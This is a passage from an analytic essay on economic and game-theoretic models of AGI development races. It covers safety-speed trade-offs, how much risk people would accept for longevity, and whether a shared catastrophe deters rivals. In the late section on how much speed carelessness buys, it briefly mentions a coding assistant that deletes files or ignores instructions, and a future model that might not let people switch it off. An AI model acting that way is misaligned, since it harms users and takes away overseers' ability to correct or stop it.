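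Fear of what a winner would do can raise e further. If premise 1 is true, the loser's property, freedom and life depend on the winner's goodwill. A government might have an e of 0.2 if it expected the winner to leave it alone and share new medicines, and an e close to 1 if it expected occupation, prison or execution. The United States has an e close to 1 in Katzke and Futerman's example, where it considers subjection to China as bad as extinction. Armstrong and colleagues mention that e could exceed 1 for teams that would prefer disaster to a rival's victory, but they leave this case out of their model.

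A likely winner could therefore make the race less dangerous by convincing its rivals that they would be safe if they lost. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing technology and merging into joint projects, and in their model lower enmity between teams (e) always reduces the danger. But a promise to share power is easy to break once its maker has a decisive strategic advantage, so rivals would have to receive some of the power, or a means of defending themselves, before the race was over.

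### How much risk people might accept for longer lives

AGI could also give its makers more years of life, which they value more than additional money. Two economic calculations show how much danger a self-interested person might accept for a longer life, even without a rival.

Jones first imagines an AI that raises consumption by 10 percent a year but has a fixed chance of killing everyone each year it runs. If that chance is 1 percent and every doubling of consumption is worth the same, the best choice is to run the AI for 40 years, which raises consumption 55-fold and carries a one in three risk of extinction. If the chance is 2 percent, the best choice is never to switch it on. If consumption has the ceiling described above, then even at 1 percent the best choice is to run the AI for only four and a half years, with a total risk of 4 percent.

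In a second model, AI is a single gamble at the start. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and people have a 1 percent chance of dying each year, which gives them a life expectancy of 100 years. With AI, consumption grows by 10 percent a year or becomes infinite at once, and the death rate may also fall by half. The table gives the highest chance of extinction at which the gamble is worth taking.

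| How fast extra consumption loses its value | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowly (every doubling worth about the same) | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| Faster (ceiling of 7) | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| Faster still | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Jones describes a planner who adds up everyone's welfare, but the result is the same for one selfish person with that death rate who values each future year 1 percent less than the one before. The planner treats a 10 percent chance that everyone dies the same as the certain death of 10 percent of the population. Jones acknowledges that many people think the risk of extinction is much worse. A selfish person sees no difference, since their own chance of dying is 10 percent either way.

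The model also implies that the people at the top of an AI company might be tempted more by a longer life than by faster growth. Jones points out that rich people should be less willing than poor people to gamble their lives for growth, because extra consumption adds so little to what they have. In the version with the ceiling, someone who already consumes 1,000 times the average would accept a risk of only about 0.005 percent for faster growth. If AI also halved the death rate, the same person would accept a 25 percent risk.

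Bostrom assumes much larger gains in lifespan and reaches a much higher number. He counts only people who are alive now and gives them an average of 40 more years without superintelligence. With it, medicine might keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 percent a year, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch kills everyone with probability x, the expected lifespan rises as long as

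(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true up to a risk of about 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 percent.

The 97 percent figure depends on valuing a year in the distant future as much as next year. If people instead value each year 3 percent less than the one before, Bostrom's medium rate, the 40 years are worth about 18 years of life today and the 1,400 years about 33. The highest acceptable risk then falls to 44 percent. Bostrom also notes that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them on the spot, so people may value their first decades more than their last. Including this makes his model more cautious.

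The limit also varies from person to person. At the same 3 percent rate, someone who expects to live 10 more years would accept a risk of up to 76 percent, while someone who expects to live 60 more would accept up to 34 percent. Bostrom concludes that old, sick and poor people should, other things equal, want superintelligence sooner than healthy, comfortable people. An ageing ruler or founder who thinks only of their own lifespan would have reason to run a risk that most younger citizens or employees should reject.

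But both calculations compare a world with advanced AI to a world that never gets it. An actor in a race usually has to choose between a safer AGI later and a more dangerous one now. In Bostrom's model, an average person has about a 2.5 percent chance of dying in any year of waiting. If waiting reduced the risk of disaster from 30 to 5 percent, the chance of dying in the meantime would cancel that gain after about 12 years. When Bostrom allows for progress in safety, the best delay is often a few months or years, and he suggests reaching AGI quickly and then pausing briefly before using it widely.

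The hope of a longer life also does little to explain why anyone would need to be first. If a rival's AGI cured ageing and the rival sold the cure, the loser would live as long as the winner. That makes losing to a rival with a safe AGI more attractive, which lowers e. Longevity is a reason to race only for someone who expects the winner to withhold the cure, or who would die before a slower, safer project finished.

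Some actors also have a reason to hurry because they are already in danger. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* describes an actor that faces a constant yearly danger until it deploys a superintelligence that would protect it, while safety research steadily lowers the risk of deploying. The actor should deploy once that risk falls to b/(b + g), where b is the yearly danger and g is the rate at which the risk declines. If humanity has a 0.1 percent chance of extinction per year and the risk of deploying falls by 10 percent per year, humanity should wait until that risk is about 1 percent. At the same rate of decline, a government that thinks it has a 1 percent chance per year of being destroyed in a nuclear war should, for its own sake, deploy when the risk is about 9 percent.

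According to the post, publishing a safety technique could therefore increase the danger to humanity. If the technique lowered the risk from 12 to 8 percent, that government would deploy immediately, even though humanity would be better off if it waited. This concern applies mainly if the government would otherwise have waited a long time. If safety were improving steadily, it would soon have deployed at 9 percent anyway.

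### Whether wanting to survive makes developers careful

One objection to the race argument is that selfishness should make developers careful. They and their families would die if humanity went extinct, and they can earn huge profits only if their AI works and the economy survives. On this view, developers already take most of the important risks and benefits into account, and those who go fast do so because they expect more benefit or less danger than their critics do.

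Jones's paper on safety spending strongly supports the objection. In 2020 Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of economic output to reduce a pandemic death risk of about 0.3 percent. A person whose life is worth 10 million dollars should be willing to pay 100,000 dollars to remove a 1 percent risk of death, which is more than the average American's annual share of output. Jones assumes that AI carries a 1 percent risk of extinction over the next decade, that half of this risk is avoidable, and that spending a full year's output on safety would remove half of the avoidable part. Under these assumptions, Americans should spend 15.8 percent of national output on reducing the risk every year for ten years, even if they give no weight to future generations.

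The profit motive also gives companies a reason for caution, at least about ordinary accidents. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that supplies an AI model to competing firms, such as travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice. An agency's accidents damage its reputation or lead to fines, so a safer chatbot lowers its costs and lets it take business from competitors. Competition therefore generally leads the agencies to spend more on safety than would maximize the industry's total profit. The supplier, however, may spend too little because it receives only part of the value that a safer model creates for its customers.

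Tsoy's model leaves out catastrophic risks, for which companies have much weaker reasons to take care. A company can lose no more than it has. If a company worth 1 trillion dollars could cause 20 trillion dollars of damage, its owners would bear at most 5 percent of the loss. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) lists this among several reasons why frontier AI companies may take too little care. A government might rescue a company that it considered too important to fail. Safety research costs a lot at the start, and competitors can use many of its findings. A serious accident at one company would also damage the whole industry's reputation, so that company would bear only part of the reputational loss.

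Trout works for a company in the AI insurance business, which would benefit if people concluded that developers need insurance. But the cap on losses follows from arithmetic. Extinction is the extreme case, since nobody would be left to sue.

Executives would die in an extinction too, which gives them a personal reason to spend on safety, but a much weaker one than society has. Jones's 15.8 percent is what people should spend if they decide together, so that everyone contributes and each person's money protects everyone. A developer deciding alone pays the full cost of its caution and, if its owner is selfish, counts only the owner's life as a benefit. Suppose a safety programme costs 1 billion dollars and reduces the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points. At 10 million dollars per life, it is worth about 3.4 trillion dollars to Americans alone. A selfish owner who valued their own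 life at 100 billion dollars would pay only 100 million for it, so they could fear death, be fully informed and rational, and still cancel it.

Competition further weakens the survival motive, because an actor that holds back is still exposed to the risks its rivals create. In the earlier example, holding back reduced the risk of disaster from 30 to 5 percent, and rushing was worthwhile only if e was above 0.75. If a reckless competitor keeps the risk at 25 percent even when the actor holds back, holding back improves the actor's chance of survival by only 5 percentage points, and rushing is worthwhile if e is above about 0.21. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a more extreme race, in which the size of a disaster shared by all players has no effect on when they deploy.

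An actor who wants to survive therefore has a strong reason to be careful when their own haste creates most of the danger and they would still live comfortably after losing the race. A wealthy founder who would keep a fortune, a long life and personal freedom after losing should refuse the gamble in the original example, provided they judge the risk correctly. They have much less reason to refuse if a rival will create most of the danger anyway and would take everything after winning.

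## A model of teams that trade safety for speed

How far a self-interested actor should cut corners on safety depends on how much speed it gains. Armstrong and colleagues' race model, which they released in 2013 and published in *AI & Society* in 2016, is about this trade-off. Each team can trade safety for speed at a fixed rate, and the solution is the amount of safety that remains when no team wants to change its choice.

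In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team again gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster.

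Suppose one team has a capability of 0.9 and a safety level of 0.8, while another has a capability of 0.7 and a safety level of 0.5. Their scores, capability minus safety, are 0.1 and 0.2, so the less capable and less cautious team wins. The chance of disaster is then 50 percent, compared with 20 percent if the other team had won.

The number μ determines how far recklessness can make up for a lack of capability. If μ is 1, the weakest possible team can draw level with the strongest by dropping every precaution while the strongest keeps all of its own. If μ is 5, dropping every precaution makes up for only a fifth of the capability gap between them. The effect described in premise 2, that taking less care makes an actor faster, is therefore large when μ is low and very small when μ is high.

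### How much safety the teams choose

The solution depends on what the teams know. Suppose first that no team knows any capability, even its own. All teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. Armstrong and colleagues thought this lack of knowledge was close to the situation in 2013, when organisations knew what staff and money they had but not how hard AI would be to build.

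If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. A safe win is worth e more to it than a rival's safe win, and the winner's AI is safe with probability s, so the team gains εse/μ. But it would have won with probability 1/n anyway, and in those cases its AI is now more dangerous by ε, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost are equal when

s = μ/(en).

If the formula gives more than 1, the teams choose full safety.

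With two teams, an e of 1 and a μ of 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5 and gets an average payoff of 0.25. If one team cuts its safety to 0.4, it wins 59.5 percent of the time, but its average payoff falls to 0.238. Raising its safety to 0.6 also lowers its payoff, to 0.243, because it then wins only 40.5 percent of the time. Neither team gains by changing its safety level alone, although each would average 0.5 if both chose full safety.

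Full safety does not last because each team can gain by undercutting the other. If both start at a safety level of 1, the best reply for either is to drop to 0.82, which raises its payoff from 0.5 to 0.54. The best reply to 0.82 is 0.70, and each further reply is lower, falling to 0.62 and then 0.57 before settling at 0.5.

Now suppose that each team knows its own capability x but not its rivals'. A strong team will probably win anyway, so it has more to lose from a dangerous AI. A weak team can afford to gamble, because it wins so rarely that its own safety level hardly matters. Suppose safety rises in proportion to capability, so that s = kx. All n − 1 rivals are weaker with probability (x/μ)^(n − 1), and a team that lowers its safety by ε overtakes rivals whose capability is up to ε/(1 − k) higher than its own. Setting the gain equal to the cost gives ke(n − 1) = 1 − k, and therefore

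s = x/(en − e + 1),

again with a maximum of 1. The most capable team always wins, and its capability averages nμ/(n + 1). As long as μ is no higher than en − e + 1, the chance of disaster is

1 − nμ/((n + 1)(en − e + 1)).

The 2013 report misprints this formula, with μ^n in place of nμ. For five teams and e = 1, the printed version gives a negative probability of disaster once μ exceeds 2. Integrating the report's rule for s gives the formula above.

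Finally, suppose that everyone knows everyone's capability. Let Δ be the leader's margin over the second team. To overtake a leader with safety level s, the second team must cut its own safety below s − Δ. If it wins that way, it gets at most s − Δ, and if it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − e)s. Overtaking does not pay as long as es is no more than Δ, so the leader can afford a safety level of

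s = Δ/e,

or 1 if that is lower. If the capabilities are 0.9 and 0.7 and e is 0.5, the leader chooses 0.4 and the second team 0.2. Both then score 0.5, the leader just wins, and the chance of disaster is 60 percent.

The table gives the chance of disaster in several races, averaged over all the capabilities the teams might have.

| Teams | e | μ | No capability known | Only own capability known | All capabilities known |
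|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 5 | 0% | 3% | 10% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 5 | 0% | 1% | 22% |

These percentages are useful for seeing what makes a race more or less dangerous, but they are not forecasts, because nobody knows the values of e and μ for real AI developers.

### Close rivals, more teams and more knowledge

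When capabilities are public, a close race is dangerous because the leader can only be as careful as its margin allows. If e is 1, a leader with a margin of 0.5 runs a 50 percent risk of disaster, and one with a margin of 0.05 runs a 95 percent risk. Extra teams make close races more common. With n teams, the average gap between the best two is μ/(n + 1), which is a third of the range for two teams and a sixth for five. A higher e also reduces safety, since the second team will take a bigger risk to avoid losing.

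More teams can make a race safer, but only if each team knows its own capability and not its rivals'. The danger then comes from weak teams that give up safety for speed, and one of them can win only if all its rivals are weak too. With an e of 0.5, five teams are safer than two once μ exceeds about 3.8. In the last two rows of the table, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 to 1 percent if capabilities are private and raises it from 10 to 22 percent if they are public.

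Knowledge is dangerous in this model because teams use it to judge when a gamble is worthwhile. A team that knows nothing about its position chooses its level of safety for an average race, and the risk is never higher than when teams know their own capability or everyone's. A team that learns it is weak has reason to gamble. The risk can be higher still when teams know everyone's capability, because a strong team may discover that a rival is just behind it. When μ is large, two teams are more likely to be close in capability than to both be weak, so publishing capabilities raises the risk.

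When μ and e are low, publishing the teams' capabilities can lower the risk of disaster. With two teams and an e of 0.5, public capabilities are safer than private ones as long as μ is below about 1.67. When μ is this low, many teams are weak enough to skimp on safety if they know only their own capability, whereas a leader that knows it is far ahead can take more care.

Real AI developers are between the private and public cases. They can test each other's released models, but they keep their unreleased models and many of their methods secret. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that keeping such knowledge secret could sometimes make a race safer, but note that secrecy makes it harder to build trust and reach agreements.

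Publishing how to build a better AI has a different effect from publishing how good one's AI is. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* finds that if every lab immediately published all its capability research, no lab could get ahead, and the labs would slow down to the pace they would choose together. Actual releases come later and leave out much of the research, so they remove only part of the incentive to race.

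### The people missing from the payoffs

The model's payoffs include only the teams, so a disaster that kills eight billion people counts the same as one that ruins only the competing teams.

In this model, the risk of disaster can fall sharply if teams also value other people's survival. Suppose each team gives the survival of everyone else as much weight as its own victory. A safe win is then worth 2, a rival's safe win 2 − e and a disaster 0. Dividing these payoffs by 2 gives the original model with e halved. In the two-team race with e = 1 and μ = 1, the risk falls from 50 to 0 percent if no team knows any capability, and from 67 to 42 percent if all capabilities are public. If the teams gave other people's survival nine times the weight of their own victory, e would fall to 0.1, and the risk with public capabilities would be about 10 percent.

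Concern for outsiders makes teams more careful because outsiders benefit from a safe AI whoever builds it. But selfishness towards outsiders is only part of the problem, because the two teams also hurt themselves when they end up with 0.25 each instead of 0.5. If they chose their safety levels jointly, they would choose full safety even if they cared only about themselves.

### Races that depend on luck

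In the 2013 model, the team with the higher score always wins, even if its lead is tiny, so a small cut in safety can decide a close race. Real research is less predictable, and a team with worse staff and fewer computers may still find the crucial idea first.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck to the model for two states. If their scores are k1 and k2, the first state wins with probability

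e^(m·k1) / (e^(m·k1) + e^(m·k2)),

where e is the base of natural logarithms instead of the loser's loss. The number m measures how decisive a lead is. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52 percent chance of winning if m is 1, 65 percent if m is 6 and 88 percent if m is 20. As m grows without limit, the better score wins for certain, as in the original model.

Luck usually makes the race safer, because a state gains less by cutting corners on safety when chance largely decides the result. Luck also affects whether it is safer for capabilities to be public or private. In a simulation with a loser's loss of 0.9 and a μ of 1.44, public capabilities are safer when m is below about 6, where luck matters more, and more dangerous when m is above that. With more luck, close rivals have less reason to sacrifice safety for a tiny lead, while public information still discourages states that are far behind from gambling.

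These results are a reason to be wary of confident predictions about AGI. If developers believe that the path to AGI is clear and that small leads will decide who wins, they will take less care, even if progress depends on luck. Emery-Xu and colleagues compare this with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from 1 pound to 44 tons, and scientists still published important results on fission. As the uncertainty shrank, the United States spent far more on the bomb and became more secretive and more willing to take risks.

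The missile build-up of the 1950s shows that false beliefs about a rival can drive a race. Soviet leaders exaggerated their stock of intercontinental missiles, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States responded by rapidly building more of its own. When it discovered its mistake in 1961, it had 40 such missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The case is weaker evidence that such beliefs lead states to neglect safety, because a state can build more missiles without building each one carelessly.

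Emery-Xu and colleagues also drop the assumption that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster, since a developer that is going to lose may still train and test dangerous systems before the race ends. If overall safety is the average of the winner's and the loser's, a state that wins gets only half the benefit of its own care. With two states, no information, no luck, and both e and μ equal to 1, each state chooses a safety level of 0.25 instead of 0.5, and the risk of disaster rises from 50 to 75 percent.

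### Races in which developers can wait

Real developers adjust their level of safety as they go. They can hold a system back while they learn more about it, or release a weaker version that they understand better. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two rival states that have these options.

Each state has one of three levels of knowledge about a technology and may advance a level after each period. In every period, it can wait, use the most powerful version it knows how to build, or use a weaker, safer version. At the third level, it can use the technology without risk. Using it earlier may win the race, cause a disaster for both states, or have no effect, in which case the race continues.

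In this model, a tie can be safer than a race with a clear leader. In one of the paper's examples, a state at the first level can build only a weaker version, with an 11 percent risk of disaster. A state at the second level can build an equally powerful version with a 1 percent risk. If losing would be very bad and the weaker version has a good chance of success, the state that is behind will use it at once, despite the higher risk. If that state catches up, it can be more careful. But if losing is less bad or the weaker version is unlikely to work, the state that is behind waits, and the danger rises when it catches up.

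In the 2013 model, a less capable team is slower, but its AI is no more dangerous at a given safety level. In reality, a developer that is behind may also know less about how to control its system. A smaller capability gap could then push developers to take more risks while making each attempt safer, a possibility the model leaves out.

The experiment in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* supports the concern about laggards. Participants were more likely to choose unsafe development when they were behind, and they also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. People in an idealised game have much less at stake than companies or governments, but the result at least shows that position in a race can affect how people treat risk.

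Stafford and colleagues also find that making a technology safer can increase the total danger, as it could for the government in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*. In an example where e is 0.3, both states use their most powerful version at every stage if that version's risk of disaster is below about 17 percent. If its risk is above about 20 percent, there is an equilibrium in which neither state uses the technology while one is ahead, and both use a weaker version if they draw level.

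By the paper's numbers, the danger jumps sharply between these two cases. If the most powerful version carries a 22 percent risk and one state starts a level ahead, the total chance of disaster is about 4 percent, provided the states settle on the safer equilibrium. If safety research cuts that version's risk to 16 percent, both states start using it and the total rises to about 17 percent. Further improvements then lower the total.

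Safety research can still help. If losing is so bad that states already use their most powerful systems, making those systems safer directly reduces the danger. For other cases, Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers might sometimes hold back small safety improvements until they can offer larger ones, or focus on making less powerful versions safer.

### Fixed budgets and public commitments

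In the 2013 model, someone always builds AI, so it has no payoff for a world in which nobody does. The model can therefore predict how dangerous the race will be, but not whether the teams would prefer no race.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When more firms share the same total resources, they spend a larger fraction on speed, and the risk that AGI causes a catastrophe rises. If the number of firms exceeds a critical level, the firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them.

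A simple example shows how this can happen. Suppose that winning is worth 1 to a firm, losing is worth 0 and a catastrophe is worth −10. Two firms are racing, with a 20 percent chance of catastrophe whoever wins. A firm with an even chance of winning can expect 0.5 × 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 10 = −1.6. If it drops out and its rival creates the same danger, it can expect −2. It is therefore better off racing, although both firms would have been better off if nobody had tried to build AGI. In an account of the research by UChicago Harris (2026), Dziuda says such firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

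Larger budgets always bring AGI sooner in this model, but they do not always make it more dangerous. Below the critical number of firms, extra resources can improve safety because each firm can spend more on both precautions and speed, but above that number they increase the danger. Limits on computing power might therefore reduce safety in an industry with very few developers. The authors propose that governments could instead reduce the number of competitors and give those that remain more support, or set up a cautious public project.

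*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* also finds that each lab has a stronger incentive to race when there are more labs. If every lab's research creates its own danger, each lab may respond to the greater total danger by spending a smaller share of its computing power on capability research. In the cases the paper calculates, the overall risk still rises as more labs join.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a firm can sometimes gain by committing to a slower and safer approach, because its rivals then slow down too. The 2013 model gives the same result if one team can choose first. In the earlier race with two teams, an e of 1, a μ of 1 and no information about capabilities, suppose one team irrevocably commits to full safety and its rival knows this. The rival's best reply is a safety level of 0.82. The careful team then wins a third of the time and gets 0.33, more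 than the 0.25 it would get if both chose at once. The rival gets 0.54, and the chance of disaster falls from 50 to about 12 percent.

Much of the danger in that example therefore comes from the assumption that the teams choose simultaneously. In practice, a developer would have to convince its rivals that it would keep its promise even as they pulled ahead. If they expected it to speed up again later, they would have less reason to take more care themselves. Developers can also respond to one another by changing their pace at any time during a race.

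### Markets with more than one winner

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, one team wins the whole prize. If several developers can earn money from advanced AI, launching first is still valuable, but launching second may also have advantages.

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that can each launch an AI system immediately or test it first and launch later. The first to launch gets a larger share of the market. But its launch also shows whether its system is safe, and since both firms use similar technology, the other firm learns something about its own system.

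Competition can then lead both firms to launch too early for fear of losing customers, or to wait for each other to take the risk even when launching would raise their combined profits. For a given first-mover advantage, they launch too early when the technology is fairly likely to be safe, and wait too long when the risk is higher. At still higher risk, neither firm would launch early even if they decided together.

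Choi and colleagues assume that a firm can withdraw an unsafe system before it does further harm. Their result therefore applies better to harms such as faulty medical advice or a wave of fraud than to an AI that escapes control. No developer can wait to see whether a rival's AI causes human extinction before deciding whether to launch its own.

### How much speed carelessness buys

All these models assume some conflict between safety and speed, but its size depends on which precaution the lab takes. In the scenario in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, a lab spends 50 percent of its computing power on capability research and 5 percent on safety. The lab takes 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

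The paper's formula implies that if the lab moved all its safety computing into capability research, it would finish only about 16 days sooner, while its understanding of how to make AI safe would grow half as fast. That is a bad trade unless a rival is extremely close. The figures are assumptions, but they illustrate why cutting a small safety effort may not make a lab much faster.

Other precautions take more time, such as holding back a finished model for three months of testing. Close supervision also slows research, as in Shulman and Armstrong's example of AI that works too fast for humans to follow. Going fast may also be dangerous even if the lab never cuts its safety budget, because it leaves less time for safety research before each more capable system arrives. Premise 2 is therefore more convincing for delays and close supervision than for spending on safety research.

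Some safety work makes a product better and may not slow development. In the market that Tsoy describes, companies pay more for a safer model because it saves them the cost of accidents. A developer could use the extra income to buy computers and hire researchers, and so recover part of the speed it lost by taking precautions.

The 2013 model can include this by reducing the speed a team loses for each unit of safety. If a unit of safety reduces speed by only half a unit, a team's score is c − s/2. This ranks teams in the same order as 2c − s, so halving the speed lost to safety has the same effect as doubling μ. With two teams and an e of 1, raising μ from 1 to 2 lowers the risk from 67 to 33 percent if the teams know only their own capabilities, and from 67 to 42 percent if all capabilities are public. If safety doesn't reduce speed at all, every team chooses full safety, however much it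 wants to beat the others.

In practice, safety conflicts less with speed when customers notice it and will pay for it. A company that buys a coding assistant soon finds out if it deletes files or ignores instructions, so the developer has a commercial reason to fix those faults. But the customer cannot tell whether the developer spent three months checking that a future, more capable version would let people switch it off. That work brings in no extra sales, and a competitor can use the three months to get ahead.

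## Whether a larger shared disaster would stop the race

Premise 4 is that rivals will go ahead whatever any one actor does. This is hard to believe if the danger is extreme, because a government that expected AGI to kill everyone, including its own members, would surely stop, and so would its rivals. The finance researcher David Tan disputes this in the May 2026 version of *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, using a model in which the size of a disaster that would hit everyone equally has no effect on when rivals deploy AGI. Several other models lead to the opposite conclusion, mainly because they allow that the rival may also hold back.

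### How the disaster drops out of the decision

Tan imagines two states that could both deploy AGI. The first to deploy is the leader and the other is the follower. The model uses five quantities:

- V is the value of a safe AGI.
- S is the follower's share of that value, which is close to 0 if the winner takes everything.
- I is the leader's cost of deploying.
- π is the probability that the AGI is safe.
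- D is what each state loses in a disaster.

The expected payoffs are

leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: SπV − (1 − π)D.

The expected loss from a disaster, (1 − π)D, is the same in both, because the leader's disaster would destroy the follower too. It therefore cancels when a state compares leading with following. Leading is better if V is above

I/((1 − 2S)π),

which doesn't depend on D. If the follower's share reached one half, nobody would gain by leading, which is why Tan proposes agreements to share the prize, along with penalties that only the leader would pay.

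Leading can be better than following and still be a bad deal. The leader's own payoff is positive only if V is above

(I + (1 − π)D)/((1 − S)π),

and this threshold rises with D. The table shows both thresholds for an AGI that is 80 percent likely to be safe and costs 10 to deploy, if the follower gets nothing.

| Cost of disaster (D) | Leading beats following if V is above | Deploying is worthwhile in itself if V is above | Range between the two |
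|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12.5 | 37.5 | 25 |
| 1,000 | 12.5 | 262.5 | 250 |

Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the suicide region. If V is 100 and D is 1,000, the leader's expected payoff is −130 and the follower's is −200, so each state would rather deploy first, although both expect to be worse off than if AGI did not exist. A larger disaster widens the range in which the states deploy at an expected loss, but does not make either more hesitant to deploy.

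When there are too many firms in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, they are in the same position, because a firm that drops out still faces the danger its rivals create. In the Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy*, a shorter version of the argument for policymakers, Tan points out that no company would normally build a product with a 50 percent chance of exploding. But in Tan's model, a state that values a safe AGI at 100 would rather lead than follow even if its AGI had an 89 percent chance of causing a disaster.

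### The comparison with nuclear weapons

Many people expect the fear of a shared disaster to restrain AI developers because it seems to have restrained the nuclear powers. Tan thinks the comparison fails. A state that does not launch a nuclear first strike keeps the peace, so waiting is worth about 0 to it. Let π now be the chance that a first strike destroys the enemy's weapons before the enemy can retaliate. Attacking then pays only if the prize is above

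(I + (1 − π)D)/π.

Here D does not cancel, so a more destructive war is a stronger deterrent. If I is 10, D is 1,000 and a first strike has an 80 percent chance of success, the prize must be above 262.5 to justify the strike. If the enemy hides its missiles so well that the chance falls to 10 percent, the prize must be above 9,100.

But this is the same formula as the threshold at which deploying AGI is worthwhile in itself, with S set to 0. The two cases differ because Tan assumes that a state that holds off on a nuclear strike is safe from one, but that a state that holds off on deploying AGI will see its rival deploy. Fear of nuclear war would not restrain a government much either if it were certain that its enemy was about to launch. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* illustrates this with a nuclear standoff that is a trust game, in which both sides get 0 if neither attacks. A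 side that attacks a peaceful enemy gets −2, because the enemy retaliates. If the enemy is going to attack anyway, a side gets −4 if it also attacks and −5 if it doesn't, because attacking destroys some of the enemy's weapons.

A state with hidden nuclear-armed submarines can retaliate after an attack, which gives its enemy a reason to wait. If premise 1 is true, the loser of an AGI race has no way to punish the winner. A rival that believes its own AGI is safe then has no reason to wait except the threat of sabotage.

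### If the rival might also wait

Tan's model has no payoff for a world in which neither state deploys, but it is easy to add one. Suppose that if one state waits, its rival also waits with probability q, and that joint waiting is worth 0. To keep things simple, let S be 0. A state that waits then suffers a disaster only if its rival deploys, so its expected payoff is −(1 − q)(1 − π)D. Deploying is better only if

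πV − I > q(1 − π)D.

With V at 100 and D at 1,000, the left side is 70 and the right side is 200q, so restraint is better when q is above 0.35. If D is 10,000, that threshold falls to 0.035. If D is 100, the state should deploy even if it is sure that its rival will wait. A larger disaster therefore favours restraint, unless q is exactly 0, as Tan assumes.

This also changes the meaning of the suicide region. In that region, a state does better to deploy first if it expects its rival to deploy, and to wait if it expects its rival to wait. Both states waiting is therefore an equilibrium throughout the region, and a larger disaster widens the range in which this equilibrium exists.

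Tan's payoffs understate how bad it is to lose. When S is 0, a state whose rival deploys a safe AGI gets 0, the same as if nobody had deployed, although Tan describes this outcome as a loss of sovereignty. Suppose instead that the loser's payoff in this case is -100. Restraint is then better only if q is above 0.54, up from 0.35. A state that fears losing therefore needs more assurance before it holds back, but restraint can still be the better choice. If D is 10,000, a q of just over 0.07 is enough.

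Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that no rival is certain to race whatever happens, and that a state that holds back makes its rivals substantially less likely to race. It can also use the time to negotiate with them or deter them. The calculation above depends on the chance that the rival will wait if it sees the other side waiting, which may be much higher than the chance that it would wait in the middle of a race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum leave open what a state should do if it were certain that its rival would race.

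### How soon the rival could deploy

The cancellation also requires that the rival's AGI be just as dangerous. Suppose a state's AGI is 80 percent likely to be safe now, and its rival will certainly deploy, but only after more safety research. With V at 100 and D at 1,000, the state should let the rival go first if the rival's AGI will be more than 87 percent likely to be safe. Tan assumes that the chance of safety after research time τ is 1 − e^(−λτ), where λ is the speed of learning. If it took four years to reach 80 percent, reaching 87 percent would take about 13 more months.

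A state in this position might prefer to keep working and deploy one day before its rival. The rival could respond by moving its own launch forward by two days. If both can deploy at any time, they may keep moving their launches earlier until neither dares to wait. This is the best defence of Tan's assumption that the rival will deploy now, but it does not apply when the rival lacks the technical ability to deploy. Tan accepts that if reliable monitoring shows that a rival is far from AGI, the leader can ignore it for now and weigh the disaster in full.

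Tan expects monitoring to have the opposite effect near the end of a race, when a state that learns its rival is about to deploy may rush out its own unsafe AGI in self-defence. The cancellation argument is therefore much more convincing for the last weeks or months of a race than for the years before.

Tan also predicts that a warning shot, meaning a serious accident that humanity survives, would do little to slow the race. If an AI crashed the financial markets or cut off power to hospitals, for example, both states might conclude that D is larger than they thought, but D cancels out. The accident could even speed up the race if each state considers its own AGI safer than its rival's.

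However, an accident would probably also make both states less confident that their AGI is safe. If π fell from 0.8 to 0.6, the value at which leading beats following would rise only from 12.5 to 16.7, which would rarely matter. The effect is much larger if the rival might wait. With V at 100 and D at 1,000, the q needed for restraint would fall from 0.35 to 0.125. Each state would also know that the other had seen the accident, which would give it more reason to expect restraint. An accident could therefore stop a race between states already somewhat inclined to trust each other.

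### Deciding before and during the race

Tan's cancellation is a special case of the RAND model by Abraham and colleagues. The table shows one country's expected payoffs in the earlier example, which had prizes of 10 and 2. Here c is the shared loss from the extra danger.

| | Rival holds back | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **Country holds back** | 6 | 3.6 − c |
| **Country accelerates** | 8.4 − c | 6 − c |

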